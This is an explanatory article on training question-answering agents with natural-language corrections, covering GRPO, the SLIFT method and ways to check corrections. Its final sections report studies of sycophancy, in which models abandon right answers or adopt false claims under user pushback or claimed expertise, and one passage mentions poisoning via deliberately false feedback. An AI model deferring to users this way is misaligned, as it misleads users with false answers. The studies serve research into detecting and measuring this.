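# Training a question-answering agent with natural-language corrections

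## What a natural-language correction tells an agent

A question-answering agent is a program that answers questions asked in ordinary language. Nearly all current ones run on a large language model, a neural network that produces text piece by piece. Developers usually improve such an agent with scores that rate its answers as good or bad, or with example answers for it to imitate. They can also use natural-language corrections, which are messages that say an answer was wrong and may also say where, why, and what would have been right. The idea predates today's chatbots. In *Dialogue Learning with Human-in-the-Loop* (2016), Li, Miller and colleagues had a simulated teacher respond to a film-trivia bot's mistake with "No, the answer is Timothy Dalton."

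Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and the agent answers Sydney. The user replies, "No, Sydney is the largest city; the capital is Canberra." Few current models would make this mistake, but the example is easy to check, and the short reply includes most of the kinds of information a correction can give.

### The parts of a correction

The word "No" is the verdict, the part of the correction that only marks the answer right or wrong. *Let Me Teach You* (Borges, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) traces the distinction between the verdict and the rest of the correction to a 1989 model of classroom feedback, which has a "verification" component for the verdict and an "elaboration" component for everything else.

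The remaining information has several parts. "Sydney" identifies where the error is, which is trivial in a one-word answer but may be the most useful part of a correction when one date is wrong in a page of text. "Is the largest city" explains that the agent named a city that fits a different question. "Canberra" is the replacement answer. The correction also implies a general rule that the user never states, that a country's largest city need not be its capital. This rule would help with Turkey and Brazil, but an agent that overapplied it by avoiding largest cities would start getting Japan and France wrong.

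Researchers who collect corrections have arrived at similar lists. Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *What if you said that differently?*, asked people to give the location, type and description of a question-answering system's errors and to suggest repairs. In language teaching, *Annotating Errors in English Learners' Written Language Production* (2025) separates the explanation of an error from the suggested edit, and has annotators judge whether the error breaks a predictable rule or concerns one idiosyncratic case, a question the Australia example leaves open.

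People tend to give specifics when asked for them. Ling and Fidler (2017), in *Teaching Machines to Describe Images via Natural Language Feedback*, paid annotators to correct image captions with sentences such as "There is a dog on a sidewalk, not a cat." In the 2,999 cases where something in the caption needed replacing, the annotators named the wrong word 2,664 times and the right word 2,674 times. Users who haven't been given instructions are less specific. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) has a separate category for replies like "That's incorrect", which reject the answer without identifying the error. Users may also just rephrase the question or ask for more detail. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) counts both as negative feedback, although in neither case does the user say outright that the answer was wrong.

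### Learning from the verdict alone

The value of the other parts of a correction depends on how much an agent can learn from the verdict alone. A language model can give different answers to the same question. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), draws one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains by trial and score, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a given text is called a policy.

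A reward is a number that scores an answer, in the simplest case 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Policy-gradient methods sample answers from the policy, score them, and adjust the model's weights (the numbers inside the network) so that well-scored answers become more likely. For a sampled answer *a* with reward *r*, the adjustment is proportional to

(*r* − *b*) × ∇ log *p*(*a*)

Here *p*(*a*) is the probability of the answer, ∇ log *p*(*a*) is the direction of weight change that raises log *p*(*a*) fastest, and *b* is a baseline, roughly the expected reward. Training makes the answer more likely when the advantage, *r* − *b*, is positive and less likely when it is negative.

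A popular baseline is the average reward over several answers to the same question. In a made-up example, the training program samples eight answers to a question about Australia's capital. Two say Canberra and earn a reward of 1, and six say Sydney and earn 0, so the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. Each Canberra answer gets an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and each Sydney answer gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25, so the next eight samples should contain a little more Canberra. This is the core of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) calls GRPO the workhorse of current training on checkable answers. Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the eight rewards, here about 0.43, which turns the advantages into +1.73 and −0.58. A variant named Dr. GRPO skips the division, which leaves the signs the same.

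If all eight answers are Sydney, the mean reward is 0, every advantage is 0 − 0 = 0, and the agent learns nothing from the question. It also learns nothing when all eight are right, though that matters less. Bay and Yearick calculated that, with eight answers per problem, 44% of groups are all right or all wrong on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 800 logged groups of four answers from a training run on school mathematics and found that 55% were all wrong and 14.5% were all right.

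Verdicts can still be useful when every answer in a group is wrong. The training signal is zero in that case because each answer is scored against the group mean. Nie and colleagues replaced the mean with a fixed scale, +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so training makes every answer in an all-wrong group less likely. With groups of four, test accuracy was 73.8% with the fixed scale and 28.4% with the group mean. With groups of eight, the gap shrank to 85.8% against 81.7%, since larger groups are less often unanimous.

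But training the model away from Sydney doesn't push it toward any particular answer. The probability that Sydney loses goes mostly to whatever the model already ranked next, which could just as well be Melbourne. This fits another result from Nie and colleagues. Their fixed scale raised the share of problems solved in one try by 11.9 points, but raised the share solved at least once in a hundred tries by only 2.2 points. Training had mostly made it easier for the model to find answers it could already reach.

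### What the correction adds

The simplest way to use the user's correction is to add it to the prompt and ask again. The agent will almost certainly answer Canberra this time, because the correction contains the word, and a group of attempts that were all wrong will then include a right answer to learn from. According to *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026), guidance after a group of failures makes a fixed number of further attempts more likely to include a success if and only if a guided attempt succeeds more often than an unguided one. As a hypothetical example, if the agent says Canberra 2% of the time without the correction and 90% of the time with it, the probability of at least one right answer in four more attempts is 8% without the correction and 99.99% with it.

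Ninety percent is plausible when the correction contains the answer. When Malaviya and colleagues tested corrections that gave only location, reason and advice, most of the errors remained. Their annotators could describe the flaw in the model's written reasoning and suggest how to fix it, but could not reveal the right answer. The model then revised its reasoning and answered again. It corrected 30 to 39% of its earlier failures on general reading-comprehension questions, depending on the format of the reasoning, and 9 to 20% on medical questions. The model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is weak by present standards, and a plain retry might also have fixed some of those answers.

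The parts of a correction differ in how many possibilities they eliminate. Suppose the agent considers eight Australian cities equally likely to be the capital. "No" rules out one, which is worth about 0.2 bits of information, while "The capital is Canberra" rules out seven, which is worth 3 bits. Knowing where the errors are can help even more. On a form with ten yes-or-no entries, someone who hears only whether the whole form is right may have to try 1,024 versions, but someone who hears which entries are wrong needs one more try. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) proves that, in certain environments, learning from language feedback can be exponentially more efficient than learning from reward alone. The proof assumes that the feedback is unbiased, that the agent can interpret it, and that the right hypothesis is among those the agent considers.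 If a user mistakenly writes "the capital is Melbourne", the feedback violates the first assumption, and the agent will answer Melbourne on its second attempt.

Ordinary GRPO has no way to locate an error within an answer. It gives every token the same advantage, so if the checker marks a ten-sentence answer wrong because of one sentence, training discourages the nine correct sentences as much as the wrong one.

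### What it costs

A vote takes one click, and the user only needs to know that Sydney is not the capital of Australia. To write a correction, the user must know that the capital is Canberra and be willing to type it. A full model answer takes the most work, because somebody must write the whole text as the agent should have written it. When the answer is one word, a correction saves little work because it is nearly the same as the model answer. Corrections save more work when answers are long, because one sentence can fix a page of text.

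Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, place text feedback in this middle position, richer than a reward and less effort to provide than a complete demonstration. The claim about richness is easier to support than the one about effort. In the study by Malaviya and colleagues, feedback took roughly 375 to 494 seconds (six to eight minutes), but annotators first had to read a passage and rate the agent's reasoning, which is far more work than typing ten words in a chat. No annotators in that study only voted or wrote full answers, so there are no times to compare with those for feedback.

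Ling and Fidler come closer to comparing value for effort, though for image captions. They trained one version of their model on a single independently written caption per image. They trained another on the feedback sentences plus one caption per image, from a mix of acceptable, corrected and independently written captions. The version with feedback scored 106.1 on their combined measure, against 104.9 for the other. That is a small gain on a 2017 system, and part of it came from the different captions rather than the feedback sentences.

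### Using a correction and learning it

While the user's correction is in the prompt, the agent can use it to get the second attempt right and to answer follow-up questions about Canberra correctly. When another user asks the same question in a new conversation, the agent has the same weights but no correction in its prompt, so it answers Sydney again. The agent has learned the correction only if its later first attempts improve without a correction in the prompt.

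An agent can get better at using corrections without getting better at answering unaided. Song and colleagues trained models on reasoning puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing, with a critique between the first attempt and the second. When they rewarded both attempts, second attempts improved but first attempts hardly did. This is because the objective was the sum of the two rewards, which a policy can raise by getting better at following critiques. That skill does little for users who want a good answer straight away. To improve first attempts, training has to target them directly.

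Training an agent on corrections usually means fine-tuning, which changes the weights of an already trained model by training it further on new material. Changing all the weights of a large model takes a lot of computation. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) leave the original weights frozen and train a small addition to them, made by multiplying two thin matrices. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries, an adapter of rank 64 has about 3% as many numbers to train as the full matrix.

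Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the answers or the probabilities of another, the teacher. In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model with the correction in its prompt. The usual measure of how far the student and teacher differ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It takes the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's for each possible answer, then averages these logarithms, weighted by the teacher's probabilities. It is zero when the two agree everywhere. If the teacher gives Canberra 95% and Sydney 5% while the student gives 10% and 90% (invented figures again), the divergence is about 2.0. Swapping the teacher's and student's probabilities gives about 2.4, so the direction matters. Trainers also use KL divergence to penalise a model for drifting too far from an earlier version of itself.

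Only some of these methods are reinforcement learning. GRPO is, because it trains the agent to increase a reward. Fine-tuning an agent on the rewritten answer "Canberra" is imitation and needs no reward. A correction memory involves no training; it stores past corrections and puts relevant ones back into the prompt, so the agent can keep using them after the conversation has ended. Imitation and reinforcement learning can overlap, though. Song and colleagues point out that imitating only the second attempts that a checker marks correct amounts to a policy-gradient update with a reward of 1 for right answers, 0 for wrong ones, and no baseline.

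Every method follows the same order. First, someone collects the reply from the conversation and establishes what it claims. A human or automatic checker then decides whether Canberra is the capital of Australia before the claim reaches anyone else. If the correction is accepted, it goes into the memory or into training. The last step is to test the agent in a new conversation without showing it the correction. The test questions cover the capital of Australia in several wordings, the capital of Turkey, and the largest city in Australia, for which the right answer is still Sydney.

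## Collecting corrections and working out what they claim

Corrections can come from paid annotators, users of a deployed system, tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter, or other language models acting as judges. The source affects what a correction costs, how detailed it is and what kinds of errors it is likely to contain.

### Four sources of corrections

Annotators charge for every item. Li, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Using Interactive Feedback to Improve the Accuracy and Explainability*, paid crowdworkers $0.40 for each answer they rated and commented on. At that rate, the 9,434 items in their FeedbackQA dataset cost about $3,800 before fees. Annotators supply whatever detail the instructions ask for, but they are judging answers to other people's questions, so they can misread what the asker wanted.

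Users give corrections for free and know what they meant to ask, but somebody has to find their corrections among everything else they type, and many are too vague to use. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, which introduces the SLIFT training framework, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade the first follow-up message in thousands of logged conversations. It rated 50.4% of the messages from real users as fully usable, meaning they were relevant to the answer, identified a fault in it, and were specific enough to act on. When a model played the user, the figure was 97.0%. A training method that works on simulated users may therefore do much worse on real ones.

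Tools cost little to run and give precise results about what they test. A code interpreter can report the line where a program failed, and a search for Australia's capital will return a page containing the word Canberra. But raw tool output becomes a correction only after something works out what it implies about the answer. A page about Australian cities, for example, might mention Sydney ten times and Canberra once. Errors are likely to come from outdated or irrelevant pages and from tests that check the wrong thing.

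A model judge can comment on every answer, in whatever detail the prompt specifies. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, report spending about $2,000 on calls to Google's Gemini models for a study that needed thousands of revisions and judgments. That total isn't a price per correction, so it can't be compared directly with the $0.40 above. The main risk is that a judge misses the same errors as the agent, which the same study measured.

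### Two early attempts

FeedbackQA predates chatbots that could readily act on written comments. Its system answered questions about Covid-19 by choosing a passage from government and World Health Organization websites. Its developers first collected 2,951 passages and 27,722 questions, then asked crowdworkers to stand in for users of the trained system. Each worker saw a question written in advance and the system's top two passages, rated each passage on a four-step scale from "bad" to "excellent", and explained the rating in writing. Three workers judged each question-passage pair. In a sample of 100 explanations, those for bad answers mostly pointed out irrelevant or missing content.

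The researchers then trained a second model on the feedback to re-score the passages. The share of questions with the right passage ranked first rose from 64.8% to 66.6%. A re-scoring model trained on the original questions and passages reached 66.0%, and one trained on both the original data and the feedback reached 68.0%. The feedback also raised the share from 67.4% to 69.1% for a stronger system that no worker had rated.

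All of these gains came from the ratings. A version that wrote an explanation before giving its rating did slightly worse on validation questions than one that gave only a rating (68.7% against 68.9%). Li and colleagues suspect that 9,434 items were too few for the harder task. The explanations were more useful to people. In a small test with 60 answers and two crowdworkers per answer, the workers matched the original ratings 69% of the time without an explanation, 74% with a plain summary of the passage, 82% with an explanation from a model trained on the feedback, and 88% with a human-written explanation.

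Labutov, Yang and Mitchell (2019), in *Learning to Learn Semantic Parsers from Natural Language Supervision*, had already tried to make a machine use the wording of the feedback. Their system translated questions about emails and biographies into formal queries that a computer can run. It then described its query in plain English, so that a user who didn't know the query language, or even the answer to the question, could correct it with a reply such as "no, what I really meant was before his job, not after".

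The researchers trained two parsers, programs that turn sentences into queries. The task parser read only the question, and the feedback parser read the question and the reply. The score of a candidate query *y* was the product of the two probabilities:

*P*(*y*) ∝ *P*<sub>task</sub>(*y* | question) × *P*<sub>feedback</sub>(*y* | question, reply)

Suppose the user rejects the system's query and two candidates remain. If the task parser gives them 0.3 and 0.1 and the feedback parser gives them 0.2 and 0.7 (invented figures), the products are 0.06 and 0.07, so the second candidate wins. Training then made both parsers more likely to produce the winner. After training, the task parser answered new questions without feedback, much as a student model does after self-distillation.

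Crowdworkers wrote 4,321 feedback messages for this project. The parsers started from only 300 questions with known correct queries. On 1,285 test questions, the version that used the feedback beat one that used only the users' rejections of queries, and its lead grew as more questions received feedback. Rejections alone helped only a little.

Labutov and colleagues also had the correct query for every question, so they could count the workers' own mistakes. In about 4% of all messages (roughly 170), workers objected to a correct query, and in about 1% (roughly 40), they accepted a wrong one. Since only some of the queries were correct, the chance that a worker would object to a correct one was higher than 4%. Workers missed more errors when the correct query was long, but length made little difference to how often they objected to correct queries. These workers were told to look for errors,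 so ordinary users who take an answer on trust will probably miss more.

### The fix, the problem, or just "wrong"

Current language models can read a correction without a separate parser, so researchers can now ask how much each part of it helps. In September 2026, Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared three levels of feedback. They planted the errors themselves so that they would know exactly what was wrong with each answer. They started with 500 difficult questions, mostly on software, mathematics and logic, and answers from OpenAI's o3 model. A second model then wrote four damaged versions of each answer, 2,000 in total. One version swapped a name or number for a wrong one, another reversed a cause and its effect, a third left out an essential detail, and a fourth flipped a logical condition.

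The model that introduced the errors also wrote three short replies to each answer, in the style of an impatient user. One gave the correct answer, one pointed to the error without correcting it, and one said only that the answer was wrong. For the question about Australia's capital, these might be "It's Canberra", "Are you sure about Sydney?" and "Wrong."

Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then revised the damaged answers, with and without a reply. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, decided whether each revision had repaired the planted error. It always received the full fix, even when the revising model had received only "Wrong."

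| Reply in the prompt | Repaired by Gemini 3 Flash | Repaired by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| "Wrong" | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| The problem | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| The fix | 95.6% | 80.8% |

For both models, the bare objection produced about a third of the improvement that the full fix did. The weaker model gained far more at every level, since the stronger one could already find most of the errors. The paper's running text gives different figures for Qwen3-8B, 42.7% without a reply and 77.9% with the fix, but the gain is over 30 points either way. The results for the two weaker replies are based on 400 damaged answers each.

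A bare objection can also make a model less likely to fix its error. In a breakdown by error type, Gemini 3 Flash repaired reversed causes and effects 84.8% of the time without a reply and 79.6% of the time after a reply saying only that the answer was wrong. One possible reason is that a model that can't locate the error may change something that was right. The experiment involved no training, so it measures how well models use a correction, not whether they learn from it.

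### Finding corrections in ordinary conversations

Most users never fill in a feedback form, so developers have to find their corrections in chat logs. Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave a language model entire conversations and told it to pick out messages in which the user repeated or rephrased a request, pointed out an error (with or without correcting it), or questioned the answer. They told it to ignore normal conversation, such as a new question.

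Some of the feedback the model found applied only to the user who wrote it. For example, a user who had asked for a pasta recipe might later say that it should be vegan, but that doesn't make the recipe wrong for the next person. So the researchers had a second model decide whether each piece of feedback would improve the answer for anyone who asked the same question. Only 47.9% passed. A human annotator reviewed 165 of these decisions and found 86.1% correct and 7.3% incorrect; the annotator didn't know enough to judge the rest.

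On 1,000 examples from real conversations, feedback raised the share of revisions that dealt with the user's complaint from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for Qwen3-8B. These figures are much less reliable than the ones for planted errors. The judge checked only whether the revision did what the user wanted, which is easier for a model that was given the request. The judge's agreement with human annotators was also only 0.24 on real conversations, compared with 0.81 on planted errors, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

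There would be little reason to search through chat logs if model judges could find the same errors as users. To test this, the researchers took the 205 damaged answers that Gemini 3 Flash had repaired only when the prompt included the user's fix. Each answer had one repaired revision and one that still contained the error. The researchers asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which revision was better, this time without showing it the user's reply or the fix. It chose the repaired answer in 54.6% of cases and the faulty one in 39.0%, and called the rest a tie. In 215 similar cases from real conversations, it preferred the revision that addressed the complaint only 34.0% of the time.

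Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that users supply information that the models don't have. But when a judge compared each original answer with its damaged copy, it chose the original at least 96.6% of the time for every type of damage, so it could usually detect an error when nothing else differed. The revisions also differed in wording and layout, and those made without feedback contained more changes of style. This polish may have caused the judge to miss errors it could otherwise detect.

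This matters to anyone who uses a model judge to find out whether corrections are worth collecting. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* compared answers that used the feedback with answers regenerated from scratch, and its automatic scorer rated the latter higher. This could mean that the feedback was useless, or that the scorer failed to detect the improvements the feedback had produced.

### Splitting a message into lessons

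A single message can contain a factual correction, a preference and a new question. If the agent says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a user might reply, "No, it's Canberra. Just the name next time. And how many people live there?" A system that trains on the whole message treats all three parts as one instruction.

Li and colleagues built SLIFT, published in August 2026, to separate them. The model that will later learn from the message first breaks it into the smallest parts that make sense on their own. It then looks at each part next to the original question and gives it one of three labels. The labels depend on the set of fully valid answers to that question:

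- **Fix:** every valid answer has the property that the user asks for.
- **Spec:** some valid answers have it and others don't.
- **Null:** the part doesn't describe an answer to the original question, contradicts the question, or is too unclear to classify.

"It's Canberra" is a Fix, because no valid answer can name another city. "Just the name" is a Spec, because a full sentence would also have been valid. The question about population is Null. The instructions tell the model not to treat a user's later request as evidence that the original question required it.

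The model's own knowledge limits this step. To label "It's Canberra" as a Fix, the model has to judge that every valid answer names Canberra, but it has just answered Sydney. It might reject a true correction as a contradiction, or label a false one, such as "It's Melbourne", as a Fix. SLIFT doesn't check whether a correction is true.

SLIFT treats each label differently when training two low-rank adapters on the same frozen model. The Generalist learns from the Fix parts through self-distillation, which permanently changes the agent's default answers. The Specialist reads a question and the Generalist's answer, then either keeps the answer or requests a small change, in which case the Generalist revises it once. The Specialist's training examples come from the Spec parts, but they request a change only where something visible in the question or answer calls for it. Null parts give neither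 adapter anything to imitate.

On WildFB, a collection of real conversations, Qwen3-8B labelled 19.4% of the parts Fix, 42.9% Spec and 37.7% Null. Only the parts labelled Fix could change the default answer.

Training with SLIFT on feedback from simulated users raised Qwen3-8B's average score on the MemoryBench test from 49.2 to 55.9, and Ministral3-14B's from 49.8 to 53.2. Self-distillation on the unsplit messages reached 49.6 and 48.7. The difference was clearer with real conversations. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, SLIFT raised Qwen3-8B's score from 82.6% to 86.4%, while training on the unsplit messages lowered it to 79.8%.

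Li and colleagues also removed components of the method one at a time. With Ministral3-14B, the MemoryBench score fell from 53.2 to 51.3 without splitting, and to 50.7 when the model labelled each part without seeing the original question. The score fell to 51.1 when Spec parts went into the default answers along with the Fix parts. The biggest drop was on IFEval, from 69.7% to 57.6%, when the Specialist was trained only on examples that called for a change and then made changes where none were needed.

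Little of this concerns factual questions. Question answering and information seeking made up 1.0% of the MemoryBench training tasks and 17.4% of those in WildFB. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, Qwen3-8B's score went from 62.3% to 62.2%. SLIFT made the models better at following instructions, but there is no sign that it taught them facts such as the capital of Australia.

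### Five replies to the Sydney answer

The table below applies SLIFT's labels by hand to five possible replies. The last column isn't limited to what SLIFT itself would do.

| Reply | Kind | Label | What the system may learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| "That's wrong." | Bare objection | Null | Sydney is probably wrong; nothing about what is right |
| "That's the largest city, not the capital." | Diagnosis | Fix | The answer must be the capital, even if another city is larger |
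| "The capital is Canberra." | Fix | Fix | The answer is Canberra, if a checker confirms it |
| "Just give me the name, no sentences." | Personal preference | Spec | This user likes short answers |
| "And what's the capital of New Zealand?" | New request | Null | Nothing about the Sydney answer |

The bare objection gets the label Null because SLIFT needs a description of a better answer, though a method that trains on rewards could still use it as a negative reward. The new request about New Zealand contains no judgment of the previous answer. It isn't evidence that Sydney was right, because users often move on from a bad answer without complaining.

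The replies also differ in scope, meaning the questions and users to which a correction should apply. "The capital is Canberra" applies to every user but to only one question, however they word it, while a preference for short answers applies to one user but to many questions. SLIFT's Specialist sees the question and the answer but not who is asking, so it can't limit a preference to one user. The scope of the diagnosis is harder to determine, because SLIFT's labels refer only to the original question and don't indicate whether the lesson should also apply to other countries.

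### Two ways to misread a reply

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, the agent correctly answers Canberra, and the user then asks, "And which city is the largest?" An extraction program could mistake this for a rephrasing of the first question, which the scheme described above counts as a complaint. The program would then log Canberra as wrong, and training on that label would make the agent less likely to give the correct answer. A method that rewrites answers could do more damage, because it would use the message about the largest city to revise the answer about the capital, and might well replace Canberra with Sydney.

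The opposite mistake is to accept a genuine request and apply it too widely. If "Just give me the name" becomes a lesson for everyone, a student who asks the agent to explain why Canberra became the capital may get a single word back. Nothing in the stored correction is false, so checking its facts won't catch the problem. A second model reviewed 500 parts from real conversations that SLIFT had labelled Fix and judged 44 (8.8%) to be optional. If it was right, SLIFT would have turned those 44 individual preferences into default behaviour for all users.

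## Checking whether a correction is right

An agent can understand a reply perfectly and still learn something false, because users are sometimes wrong. If the agent correctly says that Canberra is the capital of Australia and a user replies "No, it's Sydney", the message looks just like a genuine correction. The agent therefore needs a checker, which may be a person, a rule, a search for evidence or a model.

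### How much an objection is worth

Let *a* be the agent's accuracy, *h* the share of wrong answers that users object to, and *f* the share of right answers that they object to. Objections to wrong answers then make up a fraction (1 − *a*)*h* of all answers, and objections to right answers make up *af*. The chance that an objection is justified is

*P*(wrong | objection) = (1 − *a*)*h* / ((1 − *a*)*h* + *af*)

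As the agent makes fewer errors, an unchecked objection is less likely to be justified, even if users are as careful as before. Suppose users object to 60% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones (both figures are invented). If the agent is right 90% of the time, 1,000 answers include 100 wrong ones, which lead to 60 objections, and 900 right ones, which lead to 45, so 57% of the objections are justified. If the agent is right 97% of the time, 1,000 answers lead to 18 justified objections and 48.5 unjustified ones, and the justified share falls to 27%.

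At 97% accuracy, the odds that the answer is wrong after one objection are 18 to 48.5, or 0.37. Users are *h*/*f* = 12 times as likely to object to a wrong answer as to a right one, so a second objection, from an independent user, multiplies the odds by 12. That gives odds of 4.5, or a probability of about 82%. A third independent objection would raise the probability to 98%.

A second user's objection adds evidence only if that user would have objected without seeing the first user's objection. If the second user copies the first, the objection arrives whether the answer is right or wrong, so the probability that the answer is wrong stays at 27%. If half of second users copy and the other half judge for themselves, the probability rises only to 36%. Ten accounts run by one person provide no more evidence than one account, which matters for poisoning, in which someone deliberately gives a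 system false feedback.

Users can also make the same mistake independently. Many people believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, so several users could separately "correct" Canberra to Sydney. On a question like that, *f* is far higher than the agent's average, so agreement among users is weak evidence that the correction is right.

Even a justified objection can come with a wrong replacement, as when the agent says Sydney and the user says Melbourne. If 27% of objections are justified and 80% of those name the right city (another invented figure), the replacement has a 22% chance of being right after one objection. When an objection is unjustified, the replacement is wrong because the agent's answer was already right. A checker should therefore judge separately whether the agent's answer is wrong and whether the replacement is right.

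### Ways to check a correction

The most direct check is to look the answer up. Each correction takes a search and some reading, which a program can do in seconds. This works best for well-documented facts such as capitals, and it can't confirm things that nobody has published. The pages may also be out of date or about something slightly different. Australia's parliament met in Melbourne until 1927, so an accurate page about 1910 could seem to show that Melbourne is the capital today.

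A model can also find the right page and still not correct its answer. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models a reference note after a wrong answer. On PopQA, a set of questions about little-known people and things, the note was the opening paragraph of the relevant Wikipedia article, and the models corrected 59 to 68% of their errors. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the researchers built the notes from retrieved Wikipedia pages, and the models corrected only 7 to 17%. Misconceptions may be harder to correct, or the notes may have answered the questions less directly.

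The checker should also find its own evidence, or at least open the user's sources, because a user can cite a source that doesn't support the correction. In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) tried several kinds of objection on older models and found that objections that included citations most often turned a right answer into a wrong one.

A system can also test whether a correction is consistent with facts it has already accepted. If it has on record that the parliament sits in the capital and that Parliament House is in Canberra, "the capital is Melbourne" contradicts those facts. This test takes little computation and no outside source. It misses false claims that contradict nothing on record, and it is biased towards whatever the system accepted first. If the system had already accepted that Parliament House is in Melbourne, the true correction "the capital is Canberra"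 would look inconsistent.

In a small arithmetic test in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) found that earlier text made an error harder to correct in this way. They put a wrong answer into a conversation as if Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had given it, either alone or with a derivation containing one planted mistake. When a user disputed the answer, the derivation reduced the effect of the objection by 29 or 41 percentage points, depending on the objection's wording.

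The only drawback of waiting for independent confirmation is delay, but if only one person asks a question each year, confirmation may never come. Users who don't object also provide evidence. With the rates above, about five of every 100 users who see a right answer will object, compared with about 60 of every 100 who see a wrong one. A rule that trusts any two objections would eventually reject the right answer to almost every popular question, so the rule should be based on the share of users who object.

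A correction from one expert can take the place of corrections from several ordinary users. Suppose a geographer objects to 90% of wrong answers about geography and only 1% of right ones. If the agent is right 97% of the time, one objection from her raises the chance that its answer is wrong to 74%, compared with 27% for an ordinary user. But the system can only estimate her rates if it has already checked many of her corrections, and most users have no such history. Her record in geography is also weak evidence of how much she knows about medicine.

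Expertise that users merely claim is much less useful, and models tend to give it too much weight. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, took multiple-choice questions that four frontier models had answered correctly and added a claim in favour of a wrong option. The models adopted the wrong option far more often when the prompt attributed the claim to an apparently credible source, such as an expert or an authoritative reference, than when it presented the claim as just the user's belief. They also followed sources with higher stated past accuracy more often. When a user reported that a lookup tool had returned the wrong answer, most models shifted towards that answer nearly as much as when the tool itself returned it.

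Human reviewers can weigh all of this together, but they are expensive. The FeedbackQA project paid $0.40 for each rated answer. At that rate, reviewing every objection in the example would cost $0.70 per justified objection at 90% accuracy and $1.48 at 97%. Real fact-checking would take longer and cost more. Reviewers also make mistakes and run into questions they can't judge, as the annotator for Don-Yehiya and colleagues did.

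For some facts, the user is the best reviewer. In *Interview with Minji Park* (Smith, 2026), Park, who works on keeping language models up to date, says that when a meeting moves, the person who knows it moved should decide that the old entry no longer counts. That makes sense for a user's own calendar, but it doesn't give the user authority over what the agent tells everyone else about a public subject such as Australia.

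The checker can also abstain, keeping the correction out of the memory and the training set until better evidence arrives, though the agent may go on saying Sydney in the meantime. If accepting a true correction does an amount of good *G* and accepting a false one does an amount of harm *L*, the system should accept only when the probability that the correction is true exceeds *L*/(*G* + *L*). If a false correction does nine times as much harm as a true one does good, the threshold is 90%. Two independent objections make it only 82% likely that the agent's answer is wrong, so they aren't enough to accept a particular correction. Three raise the probability that the answer is wrong above 90%.

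An agent's own confidence may be of limited use in deciding when to ignore a correction. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) tested a related idea by predicting which first answers were right and adjusting the model's internal activity so that it would keep them. This raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points for one small model and 1.0 for another. With perfect knowledge of which first answers were right, the gains were 6.9 and 1.5 points. High confidence also did not guarantee that a model would keep a right answer. One model dropped 11.3% of the right answers to which it had given a probability of at least 90%.

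### Using a model as the checker

A model can do most of these checks quickly and cheaply, so a large system will probably rely on one. The main danger is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. A model that never changes its answer avoids sycophancy but is useless as a checker because it rejects every true correction. A checker's usefulness therefore depends on both how often it accepts false corrections and how often it rejects true ones.

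Current frontier models differ widely in how often they adopt a claim that contradicts their own answer. Shapira and colleagues tested this with true claims for half of the questions and false claims for the other half. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of claims from users and 27% from apparently credible sources, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%.

These averages mix true and false claims, but they still set limits on how often each model accepted either kind. Opus 5 accepted at most 42% of users' true claims, even assuming it accepted no false ones. Sonnet 5 accepted at least 56% of users' false claims, and at least 96% of those credited to credible sources, even assuming it accepted every true one. The researchers had chosen wrong options that another model found plausible, so these false claims were probably harder to spot than most. Still, neither model would be a good checker if it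 judged corrections this way, because Opus 5 would reject too many true ones and Sonnet 5 would accept too many false ones.

Two models can also change their answers equally often for different reasons. When a user voiced a fairly confident opposing opinion in Huang and Zhang's arithmetic problems, Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than right ones. Under most kinds of polite pushback, it redid the calculation in 70 to 91% of its replies, compared with 15% when nobody had objected. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones, mostly without showing any calculation. Sinha (2026) likewise found in *SycoBench-600* that willingness to change answers does not by itself make a model selective about which ones it changes.

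The wording of an objection also affects whether a model changes its answer. On moral questions, Huang and Zhang found almost no relationship between how much models shifted when users stated the opposite view and how much they shifted when users only challenged the answer. Compared with no pushback, stating the opposite view raised the rate at which GPT-5 mini changed its verdict by 38 points, while a mild challenge raised it by only 5. Moral questions have no answer key, so these figures don't measure errors. They are still a reason to test a checker on both "It's Melbourne" and "That's wrong", since a model that resists one may not resist the other.

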